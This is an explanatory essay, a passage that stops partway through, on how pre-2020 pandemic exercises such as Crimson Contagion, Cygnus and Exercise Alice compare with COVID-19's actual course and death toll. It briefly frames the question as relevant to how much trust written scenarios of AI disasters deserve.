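# Did pandemic exercises held before 2020 anticipate COVID-19, and what does their record imply for AI foresight?

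## What a pandemic exercise is, and how COVID-19 unfolded

A pandemic exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, doctors and sometimes business people respond to a fictional outbreak. Governments, international bodies and university research centres have run such exercises regularly since about 2001. The organisers choose a pathogen, write a story about its spread and reveal it to the participants in stages. The participants then say what they would do or, in more elaborate exercises, carry out part of the response.

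COVID-19 was the first new pandemic to kill millions of people after these exercises became common, so it offers an unusual chance to compare imagined pandemics with a real one that thousands of researchers measured closely. The comparison may also interest people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. They now write detailed accounts of how an AI disaster might happen, and it is not obvious how much trust these accounts deserve.

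### How an exercise works

The US government's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program has seven types of emergency exercise. CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*, a guide for Californian hospitals, divides them into discussion-based exercises, in which people talk through their plans, and operations-based exercises, in which they carry out some of them. Nearly all the pandemic exercises that matter here were either tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based, or functional exercises, which are operations-based.

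A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which players decide how to respond to a scripted emergency. ASEAN (2020), the association of South-East Asian states, says such exercises are held "generally in an informal, low-stress environment" to find problems and refine existing plans. A facilitator might announce that it is day 12, that two cities have 400 cases between them and that nurses have stopped coming to work. The players then discuss whether to close the schools, who gets the antiviral drugs and who tells the public. Once they have decided, the facilitator moves the scenario to day 30, when the situation is worse. An exercise may take only an afternoon, which makes it cheap and lets busy ministers attend. The drawback is that the players' claims go largely untested. If someone promises ten million masks within a week, the exercise continues as if the masks were available unless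 another player knows the promise is unrealistic.

In a functional exercise, agencies use their real operations centres and procedures to respond to a simulated emergency. Staff send one another actual messages, request supplies through the usual channels and brief their usual superiors, so the exercise has a fair chance of revealing a wrong telephone number or confusion over who is in charge. Staff move patients only in a full-scale exercise. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), mentions a large site, props and special effects for exercises of this kind. A pandemic goes on for months in every town at once, so it can't be staged on a single site as a plane crash can.

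A small team of emergency planners in a ministry, contractors, or researchers at a university centre writes the script. They first choose which plans or abilities to test, then write a story that puts those under strain. If a health ministry wants to know whether its mortuaries could cope, for example, the script needs many deaths. The severity of the imagined disease is therefore partly a design choice, and often not the planners' best guess about the next pandemic. Planners also tend to fix the course of the epidemic beforehand, so players who close the borders on day 10 may face the same number of cases on day 30 as players who left them open.

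Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, their account of what the exercise revealed and what should be fixed. Under the American scheme, FEMA has evaluators record strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions, and joins the report to an improvement plan. For the organisers this list of repairs is the main product of the day, well ahead of anything the script contained about viruses. WHO, the World Health Organization, uses its own simulation exercises in much the same spirit, to test anything from a whole national plan to the handling of a single disease. (WHO keeps a similar phrase, "after action review", for the study of how a country handled a real emergency.)

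Nine exercises recur in arguments about COVID-19:

| Exercise | Date | Organiser | Imagined pathogen | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | June 2001 | Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and partners | Smallpox | Tabletop |
| Atlantic Storm | January 2005 | Center for Biosecurity, University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and partners | Smallpox | Tabletop |
| Winter Willow | January–February 2007 | UK Department of Health and partners | Influenza | Tabletop, then functional |
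| Exercise Alice | February 2016 | Public Health England | MERS coronavirus | Tabletop |
| Cygnus | October 2016 | Public Health England | Influenza (H2N2) | Functional |
| Clade X | May 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Engineered parainfluenza virus | Tabletop |
| Crimson Contagion | January–August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services | Influenza (H7N9) | Series ending in a functional exercise |
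| Event 201 | October 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation | New coronavirus | Tabletop |
| South Korean drill | December 2019 | Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Unknown coronavirus | Tabletop |

### Scenarios, forecasts and calibration

An exercise script is a scenario, or a detailed description of one way events could go, usually with no probability attached. A forecast gives a probability or a range for a future outcome, so people can score it once the outcome is known. For example, a planner might write a scenario in which a new influenza strain appears in a poultry market in March and kills 200,000 people in Britain by Christmas. If nothing of the kind happens, the planner has made no error. If the planner instead estimated a 3% chance that a new influenza strain would kill more than 200,000 Britons in the next ten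 years, that would be a forecast, and people could score it when the ten years were over.

An exercise script needs detail, because players cannot practise against "some sort of outbreak", but each added detail makes the whole script less likely to match events. Suppose a script specifies five particulars, such as the type of virus and the continent where it starts, and each independently has an even chance of turning out right. The chance that all five turn out right is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and adding a sixth halves it. A good script is therefore almost bound to be improbable as a whole, though a critic can still compare it with events feature by feature.

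Forecasters can be tested on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Scenario writers mostly don't face this test. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each and another 100 events a 60% chance each. If about 10 of the first group and about 60 of the second happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. If 25 of the first group happen, this forecaster's "10%" has meant something like 25%, and anyone relying on the forecasts should adjust for that. Forecasting skill requires more than calibration. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

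Judging calibration also requires many cases, and COVID-19 is only one. Suppose that in 2019 one expert had put the chance of a severe pandemic within five years at 2% and another had put it at 10%. COVID-19 favours the second estimate by five to one, because it gave the event five times the probability. But this does not show that 10% was correct, since the true chance could have been 1% or 40%.

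### The course of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, announced a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause, and WHO's office in China saw the notice. Within two weeks, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus, later named SARS-CoV-2. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January 2020, and a week later Chinese officials confirmed that the virus spread from person to person. WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January. When it first called the outbreak a pandemic, on 11 March, countries had reported about 118,000 cases.

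Two properties of the virus made it hard to stop. One was its basic reproduction number, or R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody changes behaviour. Most early estimates for the original strain were between 2 and 3. At an R0 of 2.5, one case leads to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection, which takes seven or eight weeks to reach if each round lasts about five days. Stopping that growth requires preventing a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R0, or 60% when R0 is 2.5.

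The other was that infected people could pass on the virus a day or two before they felt ill, and some never felt ill. Studies from 2020 and early 2021 mostly attributed between a third and a half of transmission to people who had not yet developed symptoms, with wide margins of error. Fever checks at airports and advice to stay at home when sick could do little to stop people without symptoms from spreading the virus.

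How deadly the virus was depends on what one divides the deaths by. The case fatality rate is the share of diagnosed cases that end in death, and in early March 2020 WHO's director-general put it at about 3.4% worldwide. But laboratories were then testing mainly people who were already quite ill. The infection fatality rate, the share of all infections that end in death, was far lower. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) matched antibody surveys, which reveal how many people have had an infection, with estimates of total COVID-19 deaths in the same populations. It covers the period before vaccines, and age dominates the results:

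| Age | Infection fatality rate | 95% interval | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0023% | 0.0015–0.0039% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 30 | 0.057% | 0.042–0.087% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 60 | 1.0% | 0.7–1.6% | 1 in 100 |
| 90 | 20% | 15–29% | 1 in 5 |

An infected 90-year-old was nearly 9,000 times as likely to die as an infected 7-year-old, so no single fatality rate describes COVID-19 everywhere. The rate for whole populations differed by a factor of more than 30 across 190 countries and territories. In the 39 countries that supplied data for the model, age structure accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Japan, which has an old population, had a rate of 1.75% in July 2020. The median rate across countries fell from 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% at the start of 2021. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* tentatively attributes this drop to better treatment.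 Any comparison between an exercise's imaginary fatality rate and the rate for COVID-19 therefore has to specify the country and month.

Governments responded on a scale with no modern precedent. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Italy ordered its whole population to stay at home from 10 March, and Britain followed on 23 March and India a day or two later. By early April, roughly half the world's people were under orders or advice to stay at home. Governments also restricted entry at their borders, although WHO had advised against travel restrictions when it declared the emergency. The United States barred most foreign visitors coming from China at the start of February. In mid-March, the European Union shut its external borders to most travellers, and Australia and New Zealand barred nearly everyone except citizens and residents. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, the deepest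 global recession since the Second World War.

Many people had stopped eating out and travelling before governments ordered them to. This was part of a behavioural response, in which people and governments change what they do because a threat is growing, and so change the threat's course. Most of the world was trying hard to suppress COVID-19, which complicates any comparison between its death toll and that of an exercise whose scripted epidemic follows the same course whatever the players decide.

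Vaccines arrived sooner than most specialists had thought likely. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020 and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. China and Russia had begun using vaccines some months earlier, before large trials had reported results. Rich countries received doses first. Meanwhile, Alpha, a more contagious variant, spread from England at the end of 2020. Delta, which researchers first identified in India, became dominant across much of the world in mid-2021, with an R0 of perhaps 5. Scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021. It spread even faster and readily infected people who had been vaccinated or previously infected, though it killed a smaller share of those it infected. WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023.

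### The measured toll

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO for the years 2020 to 2023. That count leaves out people who died without a test, and countries differ in how they assign a cause of death. Researchers therefore prefer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. According to WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), this measure includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed or because they stayed away from care. It also subtracts deaths that the response prevented, such as those from road accidents and seasonal influenza during lockdowns, so the result can be negative.

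WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives the most recent global figure, 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. The excess was highest in 2021, at 10.4 million, or 17.9% more deaths than expected, and had fallen to 3.3 million by 2023. WHO's summary gives no range for these numbers. Its older estimate, in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), has a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. The two estimates seem to agree, since the percentages in the 2026 report imply about 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020, which brings the total for those two years to about 14 million, within the older range.

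Any worldwide death total depends on a good deal of modelling, because many countries do not register deaths reliably. WHO received a cause of death for only about a third of the 61 million people who died in 2023. For its estimates of 2020 and 2021, WHO used data from countries with good records to model how excess deaths varied with factors such as a country's income level and the share of its COVID-19 tests that came back positive. It then applied those relationships to countries without good records.

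For the United States and the United Kingdom the ground is firmer, since both register nearly every death. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, fitted a model to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, projected it forward and subtracted the projection from what happened. Their results are rates. From 2020 to 2022 the United States had 405 excess deaths per 100,000 people (375 to 434), England and Wales 268 (226 to 311), Scotland 280 (239 to 321) and Northern Ireland 235 (196 to 273). For comparison, New Zealand had 21 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, and Bulgaria had 1,070 more. Multiplying the American and British rates by population gives the approximate counts in this table:

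| Place | Period | Excess deaths | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | None given | WHO |
| World | 2020–2021 | 14.9 million | 13.3–16.6 million | WHO |
| United States | 2020–2022 | 1.35 million | 1.25–1.44 million | Rates from Chen and colleagues |
| United States | 2020–2024 | 1.44 million | 1.34–1.55 million | Rates from Chen and colleagues |
| United Kingdom | 2020–2022 | 180,000 | 150,000–210,000 | Rates from Chen and colleagues |
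| United Kingdom | 2020–2024 | 250,000 | 220,000–280,000 | Rates from Chen and colleagues |

The British ranges are sums of the limits for the separate nations, so they are probably a little too wide. The jump between the two British rows comes partly from the model's assumption that death rates in England and Wales, which were falling before 2020, would have kept falling. A year in which they stayed level therefore counts as a year of excess deaths. This assumption can't explain the whole jump, because Scotland had no clear downward trend before the pandemic and its excess still rose from 280 to 404 per 100,000 when 2023 and 2024 were included. But the longer the projection runs, the more the estimate depends on five years of pre-pandemic data. The figures for 2020 to 2022 are therefore safer to compare with an exercise, whose imaginary epidemic seldom lasts more than a year or two.

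## The view that the exercises foretold the failures and were ignored

On 19 March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about 200 Americans, *The New York Times* reported that the US government had spent much of the previous year rehearsing for a pandemic and that the rehearsal had gone badly. The newspaper had obtained a draft report on the exercise, called Crimson Contagion, dated October 2019 and marked "not to be disclosed". According to the article, reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, the government had "accurately predicted the very types of problems" that President Trump faced. Trump said the same day that nobody knew there would be a pandemic of this proportion.

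Other journalists immediately adopted this view. A presenter on NPR, the American public radio network, said people inside the government had "predicted" that it would be underfunded, underprepared and disorganised. KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities* (2020), a press digest, added that officials had done little to correct the flaws.

This view claims that exercises identified the failures of 2020 in advance and that governments then did nothing about them. "Ignored" may be too harsh for Crimson Contagion. Officials said they had no time to act on it before the real pandemic began, according to *Biodefense* (2021), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The claim of foresight is easier to check, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which ran Crimson Contagion, released the final report on the exercise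 in September 2020 after a freedom of information request.

### The exercise

Crimson Contagion was a series of four events, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). On 23 and 24 January 2019, HHS staff talked through their own influenza plans at a tabletop exercise. Officials from Chicago and Illinois did the same with federal partners on 10 April. In mid-May, federal agencies, the White House National Security Council and the participating states met for a seminar on how the government would organise its response. The functional exercise ran from 13 to 16 August.

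Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part in the exercise, along with 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations. They opened over 35 operations centres. Staff in a simulation cell played the states, agencies and companies that did not take part. Robert Kadlec, who headed HHS's preparedness office, directed the exercise. After the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, his office wanted to practise for emergencies in which FEMA, which normally runs disaster responses, was not in charge.

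In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and carry it home on flights out of Lhasa. The first American case appears in Chicago. The vaccines in the government's stockpile do not match the strain, though they can serve as a first, priming dose. The exercise begins 47 days after that first case, when WHO has already declared a pandemic and officials have counted 12,100 American cases. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

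The late opening limited what the players could learn. In the COVID-19 pandemic, day 47 after the first confirmed American case was 8 March 2020. By then the country had already made one of its worst mistakes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent laboratories faulty test kits in February, and for weeks nobody could tell how far the virus had spread. None of the 33 findings HHS listed from the exercise concerns a failure to test, although diagnostics appear among the supplies likely to run short.

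Hindsight did not shape the findings, since Kadlec summarised the main ones in a covering message dated 9 December 2019, three weeks before the authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases.

### Six findings and the events of 2020

Confusion over who was in charge troubled the players most. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department such as HHS to lead the response to an unusual threat, but gave it no way to assign work to other departments or pay them for it. A 2003 directive put the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA, in charge of federal operations. During the exercise, HHS and FEMA sent the National Security Council briefings with partly different information. Similar confusion arose in early 2020. GAO found that when the first flight of Americans evacuated from Wuhan landed, the agencies inside HHS did not know which of them was in charge.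 In March, leadership of the whole response moved from HHS to FEMA.

HHS was also short of money. Players put the cost of manufacturing vaccines alone at $6.2 billion, and the standing fund for health emergencies held very little. HHS would have to ask Congress for more, which could often take over two months, so it recommended a $10 billion contingency fund. HHS did need emergency money in 2020, but Congress moved much faster. The White House asked for funds on 24 February, and Trump signed an $8.3 billion package eleven days later, on 6 March. The longer delay came before the request, which was made nearly five weeks after the first American case.

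Uncertainty about the Defense Production Act was a closer match. This 1950 law lets the president control the distribution of scarce goods and make companies put government orders first. HHS recorded that the players never determined "how, or if" they could use it to get vaccines and medical supplies made at home. On 18 March 2020 Trump signed an order applying the Act to protective equipment and ventilators, but he waited until 27 March to direct its use against a company, General Motors. The order had settled the legal doubt that held up the players, so the nine-day delay probably owed more to Trump's open reluctance to command private business.

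The finding on supplies proved the most accurate, and was probably the most useful one in any exercise report for a health minister to read in January 2020. HHS warned that the United States could not make enough masks, needles, syringes or protective clothing, that factories abroad could not meet the demand of a global pandemic, and that countries would keep their stocks for their own citizens. All of this happened. France and Germany restricted mask exports in the first week of March 2020, and GAO reported that nationwide need quickly exceeded what the federal stockpile held.

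HHS described in detail how states struggled to request supplies. There was no standard form, so officials wrote their requests as essays. When nobody acknowledged the requests, officials sent them again, and the duplicates clogged the system. One state asked for ventilators it believed were already set aside for it, but HHS refused after assessing the state's needs itself. In 2020, officials from all ten states that GAO approached complained about how information was handled, and the problems GAO heard about included not knowing what the federal stockpile held. Officials from one state said that federal announcements of shipments did not match what arrived.

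The exercise matched the school closures of 2020 less closely than the newspapers suggested. In the exercise, CDC advised states to delay the start of term by six weeks, and some districts complied while others opened. Chicago's health department estimated that closure would cost the city roughly $40 million a week, and state officials worried about children who got their only hot meals at school. HHS concluded that states were less likely to follow CDC's advice until they knew that federal disaster money was coming. In March 2020, states closed schools without waiting for that assurance. Ohio announced a statewide closure on 12 March, a day before any federal disaster declaration, and within about two weeks nearly every public school in the country had shut. Districts did not split as they had in the exercise until the autumn, when they had to decide whether to reopen.

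### Where the report was wrong

HHS's clearest misjudgement concerned the Stafford Act, the law under which presidents send federal help to disaster areas. Declaring either a "major disaster" or an "emergency" under the Act opens FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. A major disaster declaration brings more kinds of aid, but its legal definition does not explicitly mention a pandemic. An emergency has a looser definition, though a governor must normally request the declaration. HHS therefore concluded that disaster money was "likely not available" and that a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely. The only precedents it could find for disease were two declarations in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey.

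On 13 March 2020, Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act without waiting for any governor to ask. No president had done so before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19*. In a letter that day, he also encouraged governors to apply for major disaster declarations (Trump, 2020). He approved the first on 20 March and had approved one for every state by 22 April (Congressional Research Service, *Stafford Act Declarations for COVID-19 FAQ*, 2020). They were the first major disaster declarations for an infectious disease, and they funded measures including emergency medical care, food distribution and the National Guard (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

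HHS's report does mention the clause Trump used, which lets a president act without a governor's request when the federal government bears primary responsibility for an emergency. But HHS misjudged how likely a president was to use it with perhaps 50 states in trouble at once.

The players found that HHS could not run a national response, and in March 2020 the government stopped asking it to. This gives some support to the view that the exercise foretold the failures. But the exercise's assumption that HHS would lead did some harm, because states had rehearsed with the wrong agency in charge. Officials from two states told GAO that past exercises had not prepared them for the role FEMA took on.

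HHS also had an interest in concluding that FEMA's money was unavailable, because that strengthened the case for a new $10 billion fund. Nothing suggests that it read the law in bad faith, but departments use after-action reports to argue for budgets and powers, so these reports are not neutral forecasts.

In the same report, HHS also praised CDC for successfully giving the public and emergency workers information through many channels. But in 2020, public information became one of the weakest parts of the American response. GAO described conflicting statements from the White House and federal health officials, and frequent changes to CDC's testing guidelines without a clear scientific reason. The exercise seems not to have tested what happens when politicians contradict their own experts. HHS came close to admitting this when it recommended that future exercises examine the political side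 of managing a pandemic.

Av Harris, a spokesman for Connecticut's health department who had taken part in the drill, described gaps in it to a reporter in March 2020 (Altimari 2020, *CDC Drill Revealed Problems with Pandemic Response Last Year*). He said the drill had not raised child care for nurses and emergency workers, which was a far bigger problem than anyone had anticipated, and had not covered communication with staff working from home. But HHS's final report does discuss home working, including the shortage of laptops and the limits on remote connections. Either Connecticut's participants never encountered the problem during the drill, or the lesson had not reached them seven months after it.

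### Would any exercise have found the same faults?

Crimson Contagion was one of many. GAO counted 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which two or more federal agencies responded to a biological threat. Its auditors then read 19 after-action reports closely, 11 from exercises and eight from the real outbreaks of H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika. These contained 155 problems that affected more than one department:

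| Type of problem | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating operations and supplies | 54 | 35% |
| Managing and sharing information | 52 | 34% |
| Plans, exercises and capabilities | 22 | 14% |
| Everything else | 27 | 17% |

Most of the difficulties that officials described to GAO in the COVID-19 response fell under the same three headings. So the faults existed before the pandemic, and officials had recorded them repeatedly for a decade.

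The same figures make the foresight look less impressive, because the faults appeared whatever the threat. After an anthrax exercise in 2010, the Department of Homeland Security noted that states needed to understand better what information each federal agency wanted. In 2015 the Department of Defense concluded from another anthrax exercise that the government lacked the spare capacity to respond to a biological attack. Anthrax does not spread from person to person as influenza does, yet the complaints are much the same. GAO's headings are so broad that almost any difficulty between two agencies would fit under one of them. GAO also warns that its sample does not represent all exercises.

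Other rehearsals had similar results. A month after Crimson Contagion, the US Naval War College and a partner institute gathered 50 experts for a two-day game about an outbreak in a city. According to the headline of Leaf (2020), *3 months before coronavirus, a war game called 'Urban Outbreak'*, this game also "showed we weren't ready". In January 2017, the outgoing Obama administration had walked Trump's incoming officials through a simulated influenza pandemic with a shortage of ventilators. A commentator at Think Global Health argued that Crimson Contagion exposed a failure of preparedness going back twenty years.

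A result that every exercise produces is not evidence that a pandemic is coming. If nine exercises in ten end with a complaint that nobody knew who was in charge, whether or not a pandemic follows within the year, then hearing that complaint in 2019 should not change one's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020. None of the 33 findings gave reason to think COVID-19 was more likely, or indicated its timing or biology.

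Some of the confusion came from the exercise itself, as HHS acknowledges in its footnotes. Players did not know which conference calls to join, but in a real pandemic the agencies would probably have settled this well before day 47. States complained of hearing too little from CDC, which was not using all its normal channels during the four-day exercise. Disagreements over antiviral drugs arose partly because nobody had updated the tool that shows pharmacies' supplies.

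The finding on supplies is harder to dismiss as routine. GAO found 28 exercises whose reports named the abilities they tested. None named the security of supply chains, and only four single exercises and one series named logistics and supply management. Crimson Contagion was among them. Its report described a shortage of masks, traced it to foreign manufacturing, and warned that other countries would hold on to their stocks. Most exercises weren't designed to look for such a shortage, so officials could learn something from this report that they would not have learned from every other drill. However, they could have learned much of it from trade statistics, without an exercise that involved 87 hospitals.

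Known faults are the most useful thing an exercise can find, which is a good reply to the complaint that the faults were already known. A fire inspector who reports a locked emergency exit is in effect forecasting that people will be trapped if a fire starts while it is locked, not that a fire will start. The report is no less useful because three earlier inspectors reported the same door. Crimson Contagion supports conditional forecasts of this kind, such as that hospitals will run out of masks if a severe respiratory pandemic arrives before anyone rebuilds the supply. Such a forecast does not depend on knowing the virus or the year.

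On this view, the findings are stronger because they recur. Planners cannot know which pathogen comes next, but a weakness that appears with anthrax, Ebola and influenza will probably appear with a new pathogen too, so they should repair it first. GAO similarly recommended that federal departments compare their results to identify recurring problems and their causes, after finding that they did not routinely do so.

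If "foretold" means that the exercises warned of COVID-19, the reply fails to defend the view. If it means that they described how the American government would stumble in a severe pandemic, the view is mostly right about masks, state requests and confusion over who was in charge, but wrong about disaster money and public information. The reply also applies only to faults that somebody had thought to look for. Officials from one state told GAO that no one had practised for a long emergency with high unemployment, and a planner who spent 2019 working through the list of familiar weaknesses would not have found that gap there.

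## The view that governments rehearsed the wrong pandemic

Fixing the faults that exercises reveal helps only if the exercises simulated roughly the right emergency. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel witnesses to testify. Her first report covers the years before 2020 and draws on 68 witnesses and more than 200 written statements.

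Hallett's case is partly that planners expected influenza and got a coronavirus, as the phrase "wrong pandemic" suggests. A larger part concerns the size of the outbreaks officials were willing to imagine, and their belief that nobody could do much to stop a big one.

### One scenario for every pandemic

The British Cabinet Office kept a classified assessment of the emergencies the country might face. For each kind of risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version to use in planning. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, they consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year and might kill 750,000 people.

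They had only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans. One was pandemic influenza and the other was an "emerging infectious disease" of some other kind. Hallett gives the figures from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" are people harmed but not killed:

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
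|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The UK had about 180,000 excess deaths from 2020 to 2022, which is far from the figures in both columns. Officials had modelled the emerging disease on SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and caused one confirmed case in Britain. In the 2019 assessment, they assumed that ordinary contact tracing would control such an outbreak. For influenza, they left out the effect of any countermeasures because they considered it too hard to predict. Their scenarios therefore covered a small outbreak that could be controlled and an enormous one that would run its course, but not an enormous one that was still worth trying to control.

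The small numbers for emerging diseases were weakly supported. In 2013 a committee of experts on dangerous pathogens told the Department of Health that a new respiratory infection was likely, but declined to estimate its impact. The department based its estimate on SARS anyway. The risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan, never received it, and doubts that it existed.

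Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies team, told the Inquiry that her staff could not have managed several pandemic scenarios and that the system relied on adapting quickly. Western experts generally regarded influenza as the greatest threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. But Hallett rejects several government departments' claim that nobody could have foreseen COVID-19. SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that appeared in 2012, had made another coronavirus outbreak, even a pandemic, foreseeable.

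### Planning for the deaths

The Department of Health published Britain's only pandemic strategy in 2011 and never updated it. The department assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. In the 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean up to about 837,500 deaths. It asked local planners to prepare for between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It thought containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and did not expect measures against its spread to delay it much.

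Most of what Britain lacked in March 2020 follows from that belief. If nearly everyone will meet the virus anyway, health officials need tests only to track the epidemic and have no reason to build laboratories that can test millions. Legally enforced stay-at-home orders seem very disruptive for the sake of a short delay. Officials can only treat the sick, hand out antiviral drugs, wait for a vaccine and bury the dead. The government's strategy was therefore to encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life and to keep legal compulsion as a last resort. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the national health protection agency, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned to do mass testing. For dangerous new infections, it used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases.

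The belief was reasonable for influenza. One round of infection takes only about three days, and people can pass the virus on before they feel ill, so contact tracers usually arrive too late. SARS patients were most infectious well after their symptoms began, which gave health workers time to isolate them. COVID-19 fell between the two. Each round of infection took longer than with influenza, but a good deal of the spread happened before symptoms began.

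Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in saying so, since he had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic and had not changed it. But Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, said he half agreed. And Mark Walport did not have the benefit of hindsight when, as the government's chief scientific adviser, he told the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent or reduce harm.

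When the pandemic came, ministers abandoned the strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, said the government devised lockdown in real time, with "no guidelines for when a lockdown should be implemented". Britain was probably not unusual. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said he knew of no Western finance ministry that had planned for a whole population staying at home for months.

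### Three influenza exercises

Winter Willow came before the 2011 strategy but dealt with the same threat. On 30 January 2007, officials held a national tabletop exercise set at the point when laboratories had found the virus in Britain. From 16 to 21 February, national, regional and local bodies practised their response to widespread cases. More than 5,000 people took part. According to Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*, the organisers wanted more work on supplying masks and antibiotics, handling the dead and the practical side of closing schools. They also wrote that the UK "remains ahead of most countries" in its pandemic plans.

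Silver Swan was a series of tabletop exercises across Scotland. Thornton and colleagues place it in late 2015, with 662 participants, while Hallett dates it to April 2016, which may be the date of its report. The scenario began about six weeks after the first Scottish cases, and its writers kept the number of cases largely manageable. Players discussed staff shortages, storing bodies and the difficulty of fitting protective masks to each wearer's face.

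Cygnus was the most thorough of the three. Officials had planned it for 2014, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa delayed it by two years. It ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 with more than 950 representatives, according to the *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). In the scenario, an H2N2 influenza virus, nicknamed "swan flu", emerges in Thailand. The exercise began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the British population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the forum where ministers manage national emergencies.

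BBC News reports in *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* that Public Health England drew 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus, and that officials had carried out eight of them by June 2020. One of the 22 was that social care would need much more support if hospitals moved patients there to free beds. The overall conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

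The starting dates had a large effect on what people practised. Crimson Contagion also opened in the seventh week of its outbreak, when nobody can trace the first cases or keep the virus out of the country. The choice to start that late meant that players practised managing an epidemic rather than preventing one. An exercise about a coronavirus could have started just as late.

What happened after Cygnus also suggests that the focus on influenza was not the main obstacle. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the exercise, agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, and asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission. An influenza exercise had led ministers to consider something close to a voluntary lockdown, but officials left both ideas out of the work plan they wrote in April.

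### The coronaviruses that planners did imagine

British officials also rehearsed for coronavirus outbreaks. Hallett lists six such exercises between 2003 and 2018: three on SARS, two on MERS and one, called Valverde, on how countries would share laboratory samples of a new coronavirus. The organisers of the Northern Irish SARS exercise in December 2003 noted afterwards that it had included too little discussion of preventing the virus from spreading.

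The best known is Exercise Alice, a one-day tabletop exercise in London on 15 February 2016. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, requested it because she was worried about how the country would handle a large MERS outbreak. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes the scenario. Sixty people return from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, and ten days later three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Thirty-two people took part in the exercise, including Whitty, then at the Department of Health.

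They argued most about whether to restrict the movement of people who had been exposed, including those without symptoms, and whether to do it by law. They looked to South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, and discussed using hotels. They did not settle the question. Public Health England recorded 12 actions, including:

- a plan weighing the costs and benefits of quarantine against self-isolation, for people with and without symptoms;
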